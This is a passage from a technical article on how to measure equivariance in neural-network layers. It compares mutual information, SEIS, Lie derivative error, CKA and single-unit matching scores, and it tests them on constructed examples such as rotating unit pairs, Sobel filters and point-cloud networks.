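A value of 1 is much weaker evidence of equivariance because, as with the unrestricted maps discussed earlier, every invertible layer passes this test for every reversible transformation of the image. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information for comparing representations for similar reasons.

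NMI is also hard to estimate. In a layer with continuous activations, almost every image produces a unique pattern, so even a random pairing of originals with copies looks like a one-to-one rule. Schlesinger and colleagues had this problem even with tiny two-tone images. When they kept a filter's full output, which took 45,707 distinct values, randomly paired outputs appeared to share 14.4 bits. After they grouped the outputs into 486 values, true pairs shared 7.3 bits and random pairs 0.8. But grouping discards information, and there is no obvious way to choose how coarse the groups should be in a real network.

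NMI can still detect joint codes that linear methods miss. In the coin-toss layer described earlier, two units agree when an object leans right and disagree when it leans left. Suppose changing the lighting preserves the lean but tosses the coins again. Each unit's new value is unrelated to both old values, so linear CKA and every canonical correlation are 0. The old and new patterns still share the lean, which accounts for one of the two bits in each pattern, so NMI is 0.5.

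### SEIS: joint over positions, separate over channels

Lin and colleagues apply canonical correlation to an unusual arrangement of the data. Their method, SEIS, has five steps:

1. Run a batch of *b* images and their transformed copies through the network. A layer with *c* channels on an *h*-by-*w* grid gives *b* × *c* × *h* × *w* numbers for each version.
2. Reshape each set into a matrix with one row for every position, *h* × *w* in all, and one column for every combination of image and channel, *b* × *c* in all.
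3. Apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix and keep the leading directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance.
4. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices. This gives *r* correlations ρᵢ and, for each, a set of weights wᵢ for the originals and vᵢ for the copies.
5. Compute the two scores:

S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The equivariance score is high if some linear map over positions relates the two versions. The invariance score is meant to be high only if the matching patterns are also at the same positions. It cannot exceed the equivariance score, because the cosine is at most 1.

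Here the positions are the features, and the channels are only repeated observations. CCA pairs each column with its counterpart, so it always compares channel 5 for an image with channel 5 for the transformed copy. SEIS can detect that every map has shifted or turned without being given the transformation, but it can't detect that content has moved to another channel. When a quarter turn moves vertical-edge content into the horizontal-edge channel, SEIS compares two unrelated maps.

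SEIS makes the same assumption about channels as Kvinge's cosine score, although Lin and colleagues say it captures joint encoding. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed that SEIS misses channel mixing in a network built to be equivariant.

The single map over positions must also work for every channel and every image in the batch. If a half turn reverses the sign of some channels but not others, their contributions can cancel. All the images in a batch also need the same transformation. Lin and colleagues use random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, but do not state whether the images in a batch share one. If each image gets its own, even a perfectly equivariant layer will score below 1.

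As printed, the invariance formula can fail because its weights wᵢ and vᵢ refer to the reduced directions from step 3, which the method computes separately for originals and copies. The two sets of directions can differ in size, which leaves the cosine undefined. Even when the sizes match, the formula can give a perfect invariance score to a layer that has changed. For example, if every map turns by exactly 90 degrees, the leading directions turn too, and the two reduced matrices are identical apart from signs. Converting the weights back into patterns over positions before comparing them would solve both problems. Lin and colleagues report low invariance for rotated activations, so their code may do this.

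### The Lie derivative error

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the response to very small transformations. They rotate the image by a tiny angle *t*, run the network, rotate the output back by *t*, and compute how fast the result changes as *t* moves away from zero. This rate is the Lie derivative:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x) ] at t = 0

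Their local equivariance error is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. If the error is zero for every input, the network is equivariant to all rotations that can be built up from tiny ones. The method can't test mirror flips, because small steps can't produce them. Unlike whole-pixel shifts, tiny movements reveal errors that arise when a network samples an image too coarsely.

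The formula requires the hidden action ρ. The example code by Gruver and colleagues rotates any image-shaped output back and leaves every other output unchanged, so it assumes that channels do not mix. The two brightness channels do mix as the image turns, so the code gives a derivative as large as the activations, even though the layer is perfectly equivariant.

The error is computed on the whole layer, but its squared length is the sum of the individual units' squared errors, so it amounts to an average of per-unit errors. A layer with constant output gets a perfect score of zero.

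The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, which Gruver and colleagues use to divide the error of a network's final output among its layers. The actions assumed for the hidden layers cancel out of the total, so a wrong assumption about a hidden layer doesn't change the total error, but it can distort how that error is divided among the layers.

### Which hidden actions each score accepts

In this table, "yes" means that a layer with that exact hidden action gets a perfect score, given enough images. For comparison, the last row shows the best-match correlation between single channels.

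| Score | Identity | Channel permutation | Orthogonal mixing | Any invertible linear map | Any one-to-one map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear map, no penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fitted map, *k* entries per row | Yes | Yes | Only if each new value draws on at most *k* old ones | Same condition | No |
| Canonical correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
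| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Normalized mutual information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEIS equivariance | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lie derivative error, as usually computed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Best-match correlation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

SEIS, the Lie derivative error and the best match all use "identity" to mean that each channel keeps its own content. The Lie derivative error and the best match also assume that the maps rotate with the image, while SEIS allows any invertible linear rearrangement of positions, as long as it is the same for all channels.

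The more hidden actions a score allows, the less we can infer about the layer from a perfect value, so more "yes" entries do not make a score better.

### Too few images

Joint methods have many adjustable weights, so they can find a relation where none exists. If *d* units respond to *n* unrelated pairs of images with independent random values, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is *d* / (*n* − 1), and so is the expected R² of an unpenalized regression. With 64 units and 129 images, both are 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that when a layer has at least as many units as there are images, any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every such layer whose activations are not redundant. Comparing a single unit with itself does not have this bias, because the expected correlation between unrelated values is zero.

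CKA does not break down completely, but it is still biased. For independent random activations of equal variance, the standard estimate is about *d* / (*n* + *d*), or 0.89 with *d* = 512 units and *n* = 64 images. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the figure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance level grows with a layer's width and that Procrustes scores have the same problem. A narrow layer and a wide one can therefore score differently even if they are equally equivariant.

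Chance raises SEIS scores more in early layers than in late ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, because SEIS uses positions as features. With 100 images, an early layer of 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 features and 6,400 observations, while a late layer of 512 channels on a 4-by-4 grid has 16 features and 51,200 observations.

One remedy for a fitted map is to test it on new images, as Lenc and Vedaldi do. Schlesinger and colleagues use an estimate of CKA that removes the bias. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times and compute the score each time. They set a threshold that few of these scores exceed, then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. Shuffling doesn't fix the problem for CCA when units outnumber images, because the real and shuffled pairs both score 1. That case requires more images or fewer directions.

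### Loud directions and unchanged scores

CKA weights each direction of activation space by the square of its variance, so a few strong directions can determine the result. Take the earlier pair of units that output *t* + *c* and *t* − *c*, where *t* is tilt and *c* is contrast, and let contrast have 100 times the variance of tilt. Suppose a transformation leaves contrast alone but replaces tilt with an unrelated value. The next layer can then no longer recover the original tilt, but most of the scores hardly register the loss:

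| Score | Value after the tilt is lost |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of each unit with itself | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99 per cent of the variance | 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation, all directions | 0.5 |

Contrast alone accounts for just over 99 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA discards tilt before the comparison and gives a perfect score. Tilt is a distributed code of the kind that critics say per-unit averages miss, but two of the three joint scores here are less sensitive to it than the per-unit score is. Schlesinger and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in practice when coarse sampling raised a layer's equivariance error by 62 per cent but left CKA at about 0.999.

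The opposite error also occurs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which studies when networks trained on hard tasks come to resemble one another, proves that a high linear CKA implies a good linear fit, but that the fit can also be good when CKA is low. It attributes these low scores to features that are duplicated, redundant or on unequal scales.

Similarity scores may also fail to track what a network does. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) checked whether such scores change with networks' behaviour, for example when they deleted important directions from a layer or tested networks on unfamiliar data. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while Procrustes did consistently well. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports a deletion test in which CKA similarity was still high after accuracy had fallen by more than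 15 per cent. It also describes an experiment in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA values of their choosing, with almost no effect on the network's function.

These experiments compared different networks or altered layers, not images and their transformed copies, so they do not directly show how often the scores mislead about equivariance. But the same concern applies to fitted maps. Lenc and Vedaldi also trained maps by feeding a transformed image to the network, applying the map at the chosen layer to undo the transformation, and adjusting the map until the remaining layers classified the image as well as possible. From the third convolutional layer onward, these maps led to far fewer classification errors than maps fitted to the activations, though they reproduced the activations less accurately. This procedure directly measures whether the rest of the network can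 use the transformed content, but it requires labelled images and separate training for every layer and transformation.

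## What theory says a single unit can and cannot show

Whether a researcher needs a joint score depends on how much a single unit can show on its own. Most of the answer follows from the definition of equivariance and some algebra. Derivations below without a cited source are the author's own.

### One unit by itself

Suppose that a unit *u* is equivariant without help from other units, and that the rule is linear:

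u(gx) = c(g) u(x)

for every image *x*. The factor *c* can depend on the transformation but not on the image. Four quarter turns bring any image back to where it started, so multiplying by *c* four times must change nothing. The only real numbers with c⁴ = 1 are 1 and −1. A mirror flip requires c² = 1, which has the same two solutions, and a turn of 120 degrees requires c³ = 1, which leaves only 1. Under any finite group of transformations, then, a unit that is linearly equivariant alone either keeps its value or flips its sign.

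Other factors are possible only for transformations that never return the input to its original state when repeated. For example, if a unit sums an object's brightness on an unlimited black background, doubling the object's width and height multiplies the unit's value by four.

Allowing non-linear rules adds few possibilities. If the unit's values fill an interval and the rule is continuous and reversible, the rule must be either increasing or decreasing. If an increasing rule raised some value, each repetition would raise it further, so four quarter turns could never restore it. The same argument applies to lowering a value, so the only possible increasing rule is the identity. Applying a decreasing rule twice gives an increasing rule, which must therefore be the identity, so a decreasing rule must undo itself after two steps, as a sign flip does.

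A unit's output after a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, can't flip its sign. Under a finite group, such a unit is therefore linearly equivariant on its own only if it is invariant. Measuring only invariance misses no linear equivariance in a single such unit, but it can miss equivariance in a whole layer.

A channel has more freedom because its map can rotate with the image, but its values are limited in a similar way. When the image is rotated by a half turn, the response of the left-to-right edge filter described earlier changes sign. After a quarter turn, the response depends on the original image's top-to-bottom brightness changes, which the filter did not measure, so no rule can compute the new response from the old one.

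### Two units that turn together

Richer kinds of equivariance need several units. Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, describe the possibilities using a standard result from algebra. After a suitable change of axes, any linear action that preserves lengths splits into irreducible blocks, sets of numbers that transform among themselves and that no further change of axes can divide. Quarter turns have three kinds of block: a number that stays fixed, a number that flips its sign at every turn, and a pair that turns by 90 degrees. For rotations in three dimensions, a block can have any odd number of members.

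The pair is the simplest case that no single unit can reproduce. Let two units have the activations

a = (r cos φ, r sin φ)

where φ is the direction in which an object points and *r* is a property of the object, such as the strength of its edges. Suppose that objects point in all directions equally often. Rotating the image by θ adds θ to φ and leaves *r* alone.

Both units have a mean of zero and a variance of half the average of *r*². The average product of the first unit's old and new values is that variance times cos θ, so the correlation between them is cos θ, as it was for the two brightness channels. The same is true of the second unit. At 90 degrees, both correlations are 0.

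The normalized variance (NV) also scores a perfectly equivariant pair no better than random or dead units. For an object with activations (3, 4), *r* is 5, and over four quarter turns the first unit has the values 3, −4, −3 and 4. Their mean is 0 and their mean square is 12.5, which is *r*²/2. The variance across images is also half the average of *r*², so NV is 1 if variances are computed by dividing by the number of values. With the sample variances that Quiroga and colleagues use, NV rises to 4/3 when there are many images.

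Yet the pair's response is completely predictable. For every object and every angle,

a(gx) = [ cos θ  −sin θ ; sin θ  cos θ ] a(x)

where the semicolon separates the matrix's two rows. The pair's length, √(a₁² + a₂²), is always *r*, so the two units also contain an invariant description of the object.

The two units are uncorrelated across images, so you can't tell from their correlation that they belong together. Cohen and Welling prove more generally that if a data set shows an object in every orientation equally often, the members of an irreducible block are uncorrelated and have equal variance, although they transform jointly. They add that real images depart from this condition, since faces, for example, are usually upright.

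Disentanglement scores, which measure whether a network represents separate properties separately, also have trouble with such pairs. One of them, the Mutual Information Gap, takes the unit that carries the most information about a property and measures how much more it carries than the next most informative unit. Both units in the rotating pair carry equal information about φ, so the gap is zero, the worst possible value. Tonnaer objects in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement (LSBD)* that such scores favour one dimension per transformation, although symmetry often requires two or more.

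### Which invariant sums the next layer can compute

The rotating pair's length is invariant, but computing it requires squaring, and the next layer begins with a weighted sum. No weighted sum of the two units is invariant, because its four values over a full set of quarter turns add up to zero, so they can be equal only if they are all zero.

A swap is different. Take unit A from the earlier NV example and add a unit B that exchanges values with A whenever the image flips:

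| | A: plain, flipped | B: plain, flipped | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, −4 |
| Image 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, −2 |
| Image 3 | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 8, 8 | 4, −4 |
| NV | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 18 |

Both units have an NV of 3.6, so their average score is also 3.6. But the sum A + B is perfectly invariant and still distinguishes the third image from the other two. The difference A − B changes sign when the image is flipped, so its sign indicates whether the image is plain or flipped. The next layer can compute either quantity with one set of weights.

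Whether an invariant sum exists depends on the hidden action. Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity of Group-Invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, work out how many objects a linear classifier can sort if it has to give every transformed version of an object the same label. They prove that only the part of activation space that the hidden action leaves fixed contributes. If some readout classifies every version correctly, one can average that readout over all the transformations, and the average is an invariant readout that also classifies every version correctly. For a finite group, the number of independent invariant readouts is

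N₀ = average over *g* of the trace of ρ(g)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the rotating pair, the traces at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so N₀ is 0. For A and B, the identity has trace 2 and the swap has trace 0, so N₀ is 1. The pair with the worse NV is thus the one from which the next layer can read an invariant directly.

In a convolutional layer, shifting the image moves every response to a neighbouring position, so a single unit's response can change a lot. Farrell and colleagues show that if the image wraps around at its edges, each filter contributes exactly one linear readout that ignores shifts, the sum of its responses over all positions. A layer with 64 filters therefore has only 64 independent readouts of this kind, however many units it contains. They tested the theory on a network with random weights and on a trained VGG-11,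 a standard image network, after changing both to wrap at the edges. The share of random labellings that a linear classifier could reproduce matched the prediction.

A non-linear step can create invariant sums. For example, four ReLU units can take the rotating pair and compute the positive parts of a₁, −a₁, a₂ and −a₂. For the activations (3, 4) these are 3, 0, 4 and 0, and after a quarter turn they are 0, 4, 3 and 0. The turn only rearranges the values, so their sum stays at 7. A 45-degree turn lowers the sum to about 5.7, so the sum is invariant to quarter turns but not to every rotation.

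### What averaging discards

A and B also show that a per-unit average measures the total variance but not how it is divided among directions, which depends on how the units' changes correlate. The sum and the difference, each rescaled by 1/√2, are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. On either set of axes, the variances across transformations add up to 12 and the variances across images add up to 3.33. The original axes divide these totals evenly, while the new ones put all the variation due to flipping into the difference.

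The effect grows with the number of units. Suppose that *n* units each have variance σ² and that every two of them have correlation ρ. A readout that weights them equally, scaled so that its weights have length 1, has variance

σ² (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

With 100 units and a correlation of 0.1, the factor in brackets is 10.9. Now apply the formula separately to changes caused by the transformation and changes caused by switching images, which can have different correlations. If every unit has an NV of 0.1, the readout's ratio is 0.1 times the first factor divided by the second:

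| Correlation of transformation-driven changes | Correlation of image-driven changes | NV of each unit | NV of the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All four layers have the same average per-unit score. In the second layer, transforming an image changes the readout slightly more than replacing the image does. The third layer's readout is more than a hundred times as stable by the same measure. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook in any one pair of units.

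Neuroscientists know this factor from studies of noise. In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) consider identical neurons whose responses vary from trial to trial, and ask how well their summed activity distinguishes two stimuli. In their example, 100 independent neurons give a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. With a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, the ratio falls to 9, and using 1,000 neurons raises it only to 10. In an artificial network, the changes caused by a transformation take the place of the noise. Unlike noise, a researcher can compute these changes exactly, because the same image always produces the same activations.

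Equal weighting is only one possible readout. In the second layer of the table, the equal-weight direction has 10.9 times the transformation-driven variance of a single unit, but each of the 99 directions perpendicular to it has only 0.9 times as much. A next layer that avoided the equal-weight direction would therefore receive a slightly more stable signal than it would from single units. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke make the same point about brains, where correlated noise can harm a code, improve it or have no effect, depending on how the structure of the noise relates to that of the signal. To apply this to a network, a researcher has to examine the weights that follow the layer, or at least the full table of correlations.

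### What one can infer from a score

If every unit is exactly invariant, the whole layer is too, but this inference weakens quickly when the invariance is only approximate. A readout's standard deviation across transformations can't exceed the sum of the units' standard deviations, each multiplied by the size of its weight. For 100 equally variable units with equal weights whose squares sum to 1, the readout's variance can be up to 100 times that of one unit. If each unit has an NV of 0.1 and the image-driven changes are uncorrelated, the readout's NV could be as high as 10. The readout's NV has no upper limit if the image-driven changes cancel in the readout and the transformation-driven changes don't.

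Poor scores on individual units don't imply that the units together lack equivariance. Every unit in the rotating pair and the swapping pair scores poorly, yet both pairs are perfectly equivariant. A low average invariance score shows that units change, but not that the changes are disorderly or that the next layer can't compute an invariant sum.

A layer can also lose important information while its average score stays high. Suppose 99 units respond to an object's colour and one responds to its tilt. If a transformation leaves the colour units unchanged but replaces the tilt unit's value with a random one, the average same-unit correlation is 0.99, although the layer has lost all its information about tilt. The problem here is the averaging, since the loss is obvious from the individual scores.

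### The ReLU argument for matching single units

So far the hidden action could mix units freely. A ReLU restricts it, and this restriction provides the best theoretical defence of unit-level scoring.

Suppose a layer of ReLU units is exactly equivariant with a linear hidden action ρ(g), and every combination of non-negative activations occurs for some image. Then some image activates only the first unit. Multiplying that image's activations by ρ(g) gives a positive multiple of the matrix's first column. This product is also the layer's response to the transformed image, so it can't contain negative numbers. The same reasoning applies to every column, and the reverse transformation extends it to the inverse matrix.

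If a matrix and its inverse both have no negative entries, the matrix can only permute the units and multiply them by positive factors. Suppose row *i* of the matrix had two positive entries, in columns *j* and *k*. The product of the matrix and its inverse is zero everywhere off the diagonal, and a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero. Rows *j* and *k* of the inverse could therefore be non-zero only in column *i*, so they would be multiples of each other, which is impossible in an invertible matrix.

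Under these conditions, each unit's content either stays in place or moves whole to another unit, possibly rescaled. A researcher can therefore find the hidden action by comparing single units or channels, without fitting a large matrix. Pearson correlation suits this comparison because it ignores positive scaling. The earlier pair of edge channels with very unequal responses, whose equivariance linear CKA failed to detect, is an example.

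The argument supports matching each channel with every other channel, as Bruintjes and colleagues do, but not same-channel scores such as NV and the cosine score of Kvinge and colleagues. If a quarter turn permutes 64 channels in 16 cycles of four, those scores can all be low even though the layer contains 16 invariant sums, one for each cycle.

Two papers prove closely related theorems. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) ask which invertible mixtures of a layer's inputs have an equivalent invertible mixture of its outputs. They study how networks with different weights can compute the same function, rather than how one network responds to a rotated image, but the algebra is similar. For ReLU, they show that the permitted mixtures are permutations combined with positive scaling. In *A Characterization Theorem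 for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) study equivariance directly and classify every linear action compatible with a function that acts on each unit separately. The table combines results from both papers, with the last column added to show the consequence for scoring.

| Function applied to each unit | Permitted linear mixtures | Does the best single-unit match find them? |
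|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | Not in general |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Permutation with positive scaling | Yes |
| Sigmoid | Permutation | Yes |
| Tanh | Permutation with possible sign changes | Only if strong negative correlations count as matches |

Pacini and colleagues also conclude that if a layer with finitely many units applies a non-linear function to each unit separately and is exactly equivariant to rotation by every angle, it must be invariant. A tiny rotation can change the activations only slightly, but permuting units is never a tiny change, so the rotation can't permute them at all. The rotating pair therefore can't pass through a ReLU and remain exactly equivariant at every angle. It can remain equivariant to quarter turns, which permute the units, as in the four-unit example.

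Engineers who want exact equivariance to continuous rotation avoid the problem by using functions that act on several numbers at once, such as one that rescales a whole pair according to its length. In such networks the rotating pair can persist from layer to layer, and theory does not guarantee that single-unit matching will work.

### Where the ReLU argument fails

The condition that activations fill the non-negative region is strong. The proof only requires that, for each unit, some image activates that unit alone or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. Even this weaker condition is doubtful in a layer with hundreds of channels, many of which respond to overlapping features.

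If the condition fails, a ReLU can leave mixing unchanged. For example, if we add 2 to both members of the rotating pair and keep *r* no larger than 2, the activations (2 + r cos φ, 2 + r sin φ) are never negative, so the ReLU doesn't change them. Rotating the image rotates these activations about (2, 2). At 45 degrees the best single-unit match is still only about 0.71, but a fitted linear map with an added constant predicts the new values exactly.

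An experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that such mixtures are possible in trained networks. They used an adjustable map between channels to connect the early layers of one small image network to the later layers of another trained from a different random start. When the map could use any weighted sums of channels plus constants, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only permute and rescale channels, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points at one ReLU layer and by less at the others. Permutation and scaling account for much of the difference between the networks, but not all of it. Since the experiment compares two networks instead of an image and its rotated copy, it is only indirect evidence about hidden actions.

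Many layers also lack the ReLU that the argument requires. A researcher may record activations before the ReLU, where any invertible mixing is possible. Some networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, apply no ReLU after the addition. Godfrey and colleagues give the convolutional network ConvNeXt as an example. They also report that their result must be modified for residual networks, and that no version of it seems to hold for layers inside a residual block.

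The proof above and the theorem of Pacini and colleagues also require exact equivariance, but ordinary networks learn equivariance only approximately. Neither result bounds how far an approximately equivariant layer can depart from a permutation.

Finally, the hidden action may be nonlinear. Schlesinger and colleagues built an exactly equivariant layer by taking weighted sums of equivariant features and squaring some of them. Squaring a sum produces products of different features, which no matrix can compute from the original outputs. Normalized mutual information remained at 1, but the best fitted linear map left an error of about 0.7, on a scale where unrelated outputs give about 1. A measure that assumed unchanged features couldn't distinguish the layer from shuffled pairs. Fitting a matrix to all the units can therefore miss equivariance, as scoring them one by one can, when the outputs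 follow a rule the method doesn't test for.

### Operators that act on the whole layer

Critics of per-unit scores can also appeal to an argument from topology. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, prove that no continuous network can perfectly confine each kind of change to its own units for all possible images, whatever finite group of transformations is involved. Many researchers have hoped for this separation, with a few units for orientation and the rest unaffected by it. Per-unit scores would describe such a layer well.

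The simplest case is an image of three pixels in a row that shifts sideways and wraps around. Most such images have three different shifted versions, so the compartment for position must have three different states. An all-black image has only one version, because shifting it changes nothing, and a function can't assign three states to one input. Nearly symmetric images also cause trouble. If one corner of an equilateral triangle has a tiny flaw, a turn of 120 degrees produces almost the same picture. The orientation compartment must still jump to a clearly different state, which a continuous function can't do.

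Bouchacourt and colleagues also trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it, on rotated handwritten digits. When every image showed a 4, changing one of the numbers had nearly the same effect as rotating the digit. With all ten digits, rotation changed many of the numbers, and the change could not be confined to a small set of directions. This supports the claim that learned networks can spread a transformation across many units. However, the experiments used small autoencoders, and a transformation that affects many units may still be readable from each of them.

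As an alternative to compartments, they propose distributed operators, which act on the hidden layer and may change every unit in it. Unlike separate compartments, these operators can also represent transformations whose order matters, such as a rotation followed by a shift. Their main example, the shift operator, handles a transformation that returns to the start after *K* steps. It divides the layer into groups of *K* units and moves each unit's value to the next place in its group. A purely linear autoencoder with this operator learned to rotate simple shapes, but the same autoencoder failed when rotation could act on only two units. The tests used simple images and a fixed number of steps, and the basic version learned from pairs of images labelled with the rotation between them.

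The shift operator permutes units without mixing them, so a search for the best single-unit match would recover it perfectly. "Distributed" here means that the operator acts on the whole layer, which is a weaker claim than saying that no single unit's content can be traced.

For faster computation, Bouchacourt and colleagues also use an equivalent version of the operator that multiplies complex numbers by fixed factors. In real numbers, this version rotates pairs of numbers, and one or two remaining numbers per group stay fixed or flip their sign. With eight steps in a full turn, one step rotates some of the pairs by 45 degrees, and the best single-unit match for these pairs falls to about 0.71. The two versions contain the same information, and any score that ignores rotations of activation space gives both the same value. They differ under a ReLU, which commutes with the permutation but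 not with the 45-degree rotation.

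## Tests on networks whose symmetry is known in advance

When an ordinary trained network gets a low score, either the layer does not respond to rotation in an orderly way or the score is based on the wrong hidden action. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by building a network whose response to rotation they already know and checking whether its score is correct.

### Filters that are rotated copies of one another

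Bruintjes and colleagues tested their two scores on two three-layer convolutional networks with handwritten filters. In the first network, every filter was a round Gaussian blob, which looks the same after any rotation. Each channel's map therefore rotates with the image but stays in its own channel, and the invariance score was perfect, as expected. For the second network, they removed corners from the blobs so that the filters were rotated copies of one another. A quarter turn then moves each channel's content to another channel, and the best-match equivariance score was also perfect.

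These tests first appeared in a master's thesis, Motyka (2022), *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The same-channel formula printed in the thesis rotates the original map before the comparison, but the formula in the later paper omits this step. Motyka also sets negative correlations to zero, so a channel that only flips its sign scores 0.

Both networks have the kind of hidden action that the scores assume, so the tests confirm that the scores work in the cases they were designed for, but don't cover channel mixing. Because both networks are equivariant, the tests also can't show whether the best-match score falls when equivariance is absent, which is the main worry with a score that picks the best of many candidates.

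The second network may also have been an easy case, depending on how much of each blob was missing. A common 3-by-3 Gaussian filter has a weight of 4 in the centre, 2 on each side and 1 in each corner. If two copies of this filter each have a different corner set to zero, their cosine similarity is 34/35, so their responses to images of random noise have a correlation of 0.97. With filters this similar, comparing each channel only with itself would also give a nearly perfect score, so the test would hardly distinguish content that moves between channels from content that stays. Edge filters make a harder test because a quarter turn changes them much more.

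### A pair of edge filters

Schlesinger and colleagues tested all 65,536 two-tone 4-by-4 images, so they could count how often each pair of outputs occurred instead of estimating it from a sample. Besides the Sobel filter, they tested the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. The Laplacian treats all four directions alike, so a quarter turn of the image turns its output map by the same amount. The outputs for original and rotated images determined each other exactly at every quarter turn, giving a value of 1.000.

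The left-to-right Sobel filter, or Sobel-X, was a control that should fail. Its value of 0.195 at 90 degrees depends heavily on how coarsely one groups the outputs. Without grouping it was 0.510:

| Sobel-X at 90 degrees | Ungrouped | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the output (bits) | 9.04 | 6.49 |
| Shared by true pairs (bits) | 4.61 | 1.27 |
| Shared by random pairs (bits) | 2.61 | 0.20 |
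| Shared by true pairs, as a fraction of the total | 0.510 | 0.195 |
| Same fraction after subtracting random pairs | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Most of the gap between 0.510 and 0.195 comes from chance. On such a small image, the left-to-right differences reveal much about which pixels are white, and therefore something about the top-to-bottom differences, even without a rule connecting the two. The remaining 0.195 therefore does not mean that Sobel-X is one-fifth equivariant.

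Sobel-X fails only because Sobel-Y is missing. Let X be the response of Sobel-X at one position, which is the right column of a 3-by-3 patch minus the left column, with the middle row counted double. Let Y be the response of Sobel-Y, which is the top row minus the bottom row, with the middle column counted double. In one patch, A, the right column is white (1) and everything else is black (0). A second patch, B, is the same except for one more white pixel, in the middle of the top row.

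| | Original X, Y | X, Y after a quarter turn counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Patch B | 4, 2 | −2, 4 |

X starts at 4 in both patches but ends at 0 in one and −2 in the other, so no rule can predict the new X from the old X. With both responses, the rule is easy to see. The new X is the old Y with its sign reversed, and the new Y is the old X:

[ X(gx) ; Y(gx) ] = [ 0  −1 ; 1  0 ] [ gX(x) ; gY(x) ]

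The *g* on the right-hand side turns each map along with the image. The rule holds exactly for every image because a quarter turn moves pixels onto pixels without interpolation. The two-channel layer is therefore exactly equivariant to quarter turns, although neither channel is equivariant by itself.

This layer's scores, given below, follow algebraically from the known hidden action and are not measurements. They assume large images in which the two channels are uncorrelated and equally strong, and they ignore border effects.

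| Score | 90 degrees | 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Same-channel correlation | 0 | −1 |
| Best match, with negative correlations set to zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best match, ignoring signs | 1 | 1 |
| SEIS equivariance | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Normalized mutual information of both channels | 1 | 1 |

The best-match score does worst at 180 degrees, where each channel changes only its sign. Ignoring signs fixes the score at both 90 and 180 degrees without measuring channels jointly, but not at 45 degrees, where the channels mix. SEIS is presented as a joint score, but it fails at 90 degrees because it compares each channel with itself.

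When Schlesinger and colleagues computed mutual information for Sobel-X alone, it was low, as a same-channel correlation would be. That value is correct for the single channel but would be wrong for a layer containing both Sobel filters, so the choice of channels can matter more than the choice of formula.

### Point clouds and a wrongly assumed action

A point cloud is a list of coordinates, such as the positions of particles in a fluid. Rotating it by any angle requires no interpolation, so a network for point clouds can be exactly equivariant to every rotation in the plane. Schlesinger and colleagues compared such a network with three ordinary fully connected networks, one trained on rotated examples, one trained without them, and one untrained. For both measures in the table, lower values should mean more equivariance.

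| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA | Size of input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.000 | 5.92 |
| Trained on rotated examples | 0.3702 | 0.009 | 5.92 |
| Trained without rotated examples | 0.6413 | 0.042 | 6.10 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.460 | 0.008 |

CKA put the four networks in the expected order. The Lie derivative error ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first, although it ordered the two trained networks correctly.

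The equivariant network scored badly because the measurement used the wrong action on the hidden features. The example code of Gruver and colleagues treats any output that isn't shaped like an image as invariant, so it counts features that rotate with the point cloud as errors. As an object turns, a rotating pair like the one described earlier moves around a circle of radius *r*, so its rate of change per radian has length *r*, the same as the pair itself. Schlesinger and colleagues divide the length of the Lie derivative by the length of the features, which gives exactly 1 for this pair. The measured 0.9999 is what one would expect from a layer made up almost entirely of such pairs. With the correct action, the error would be zero.

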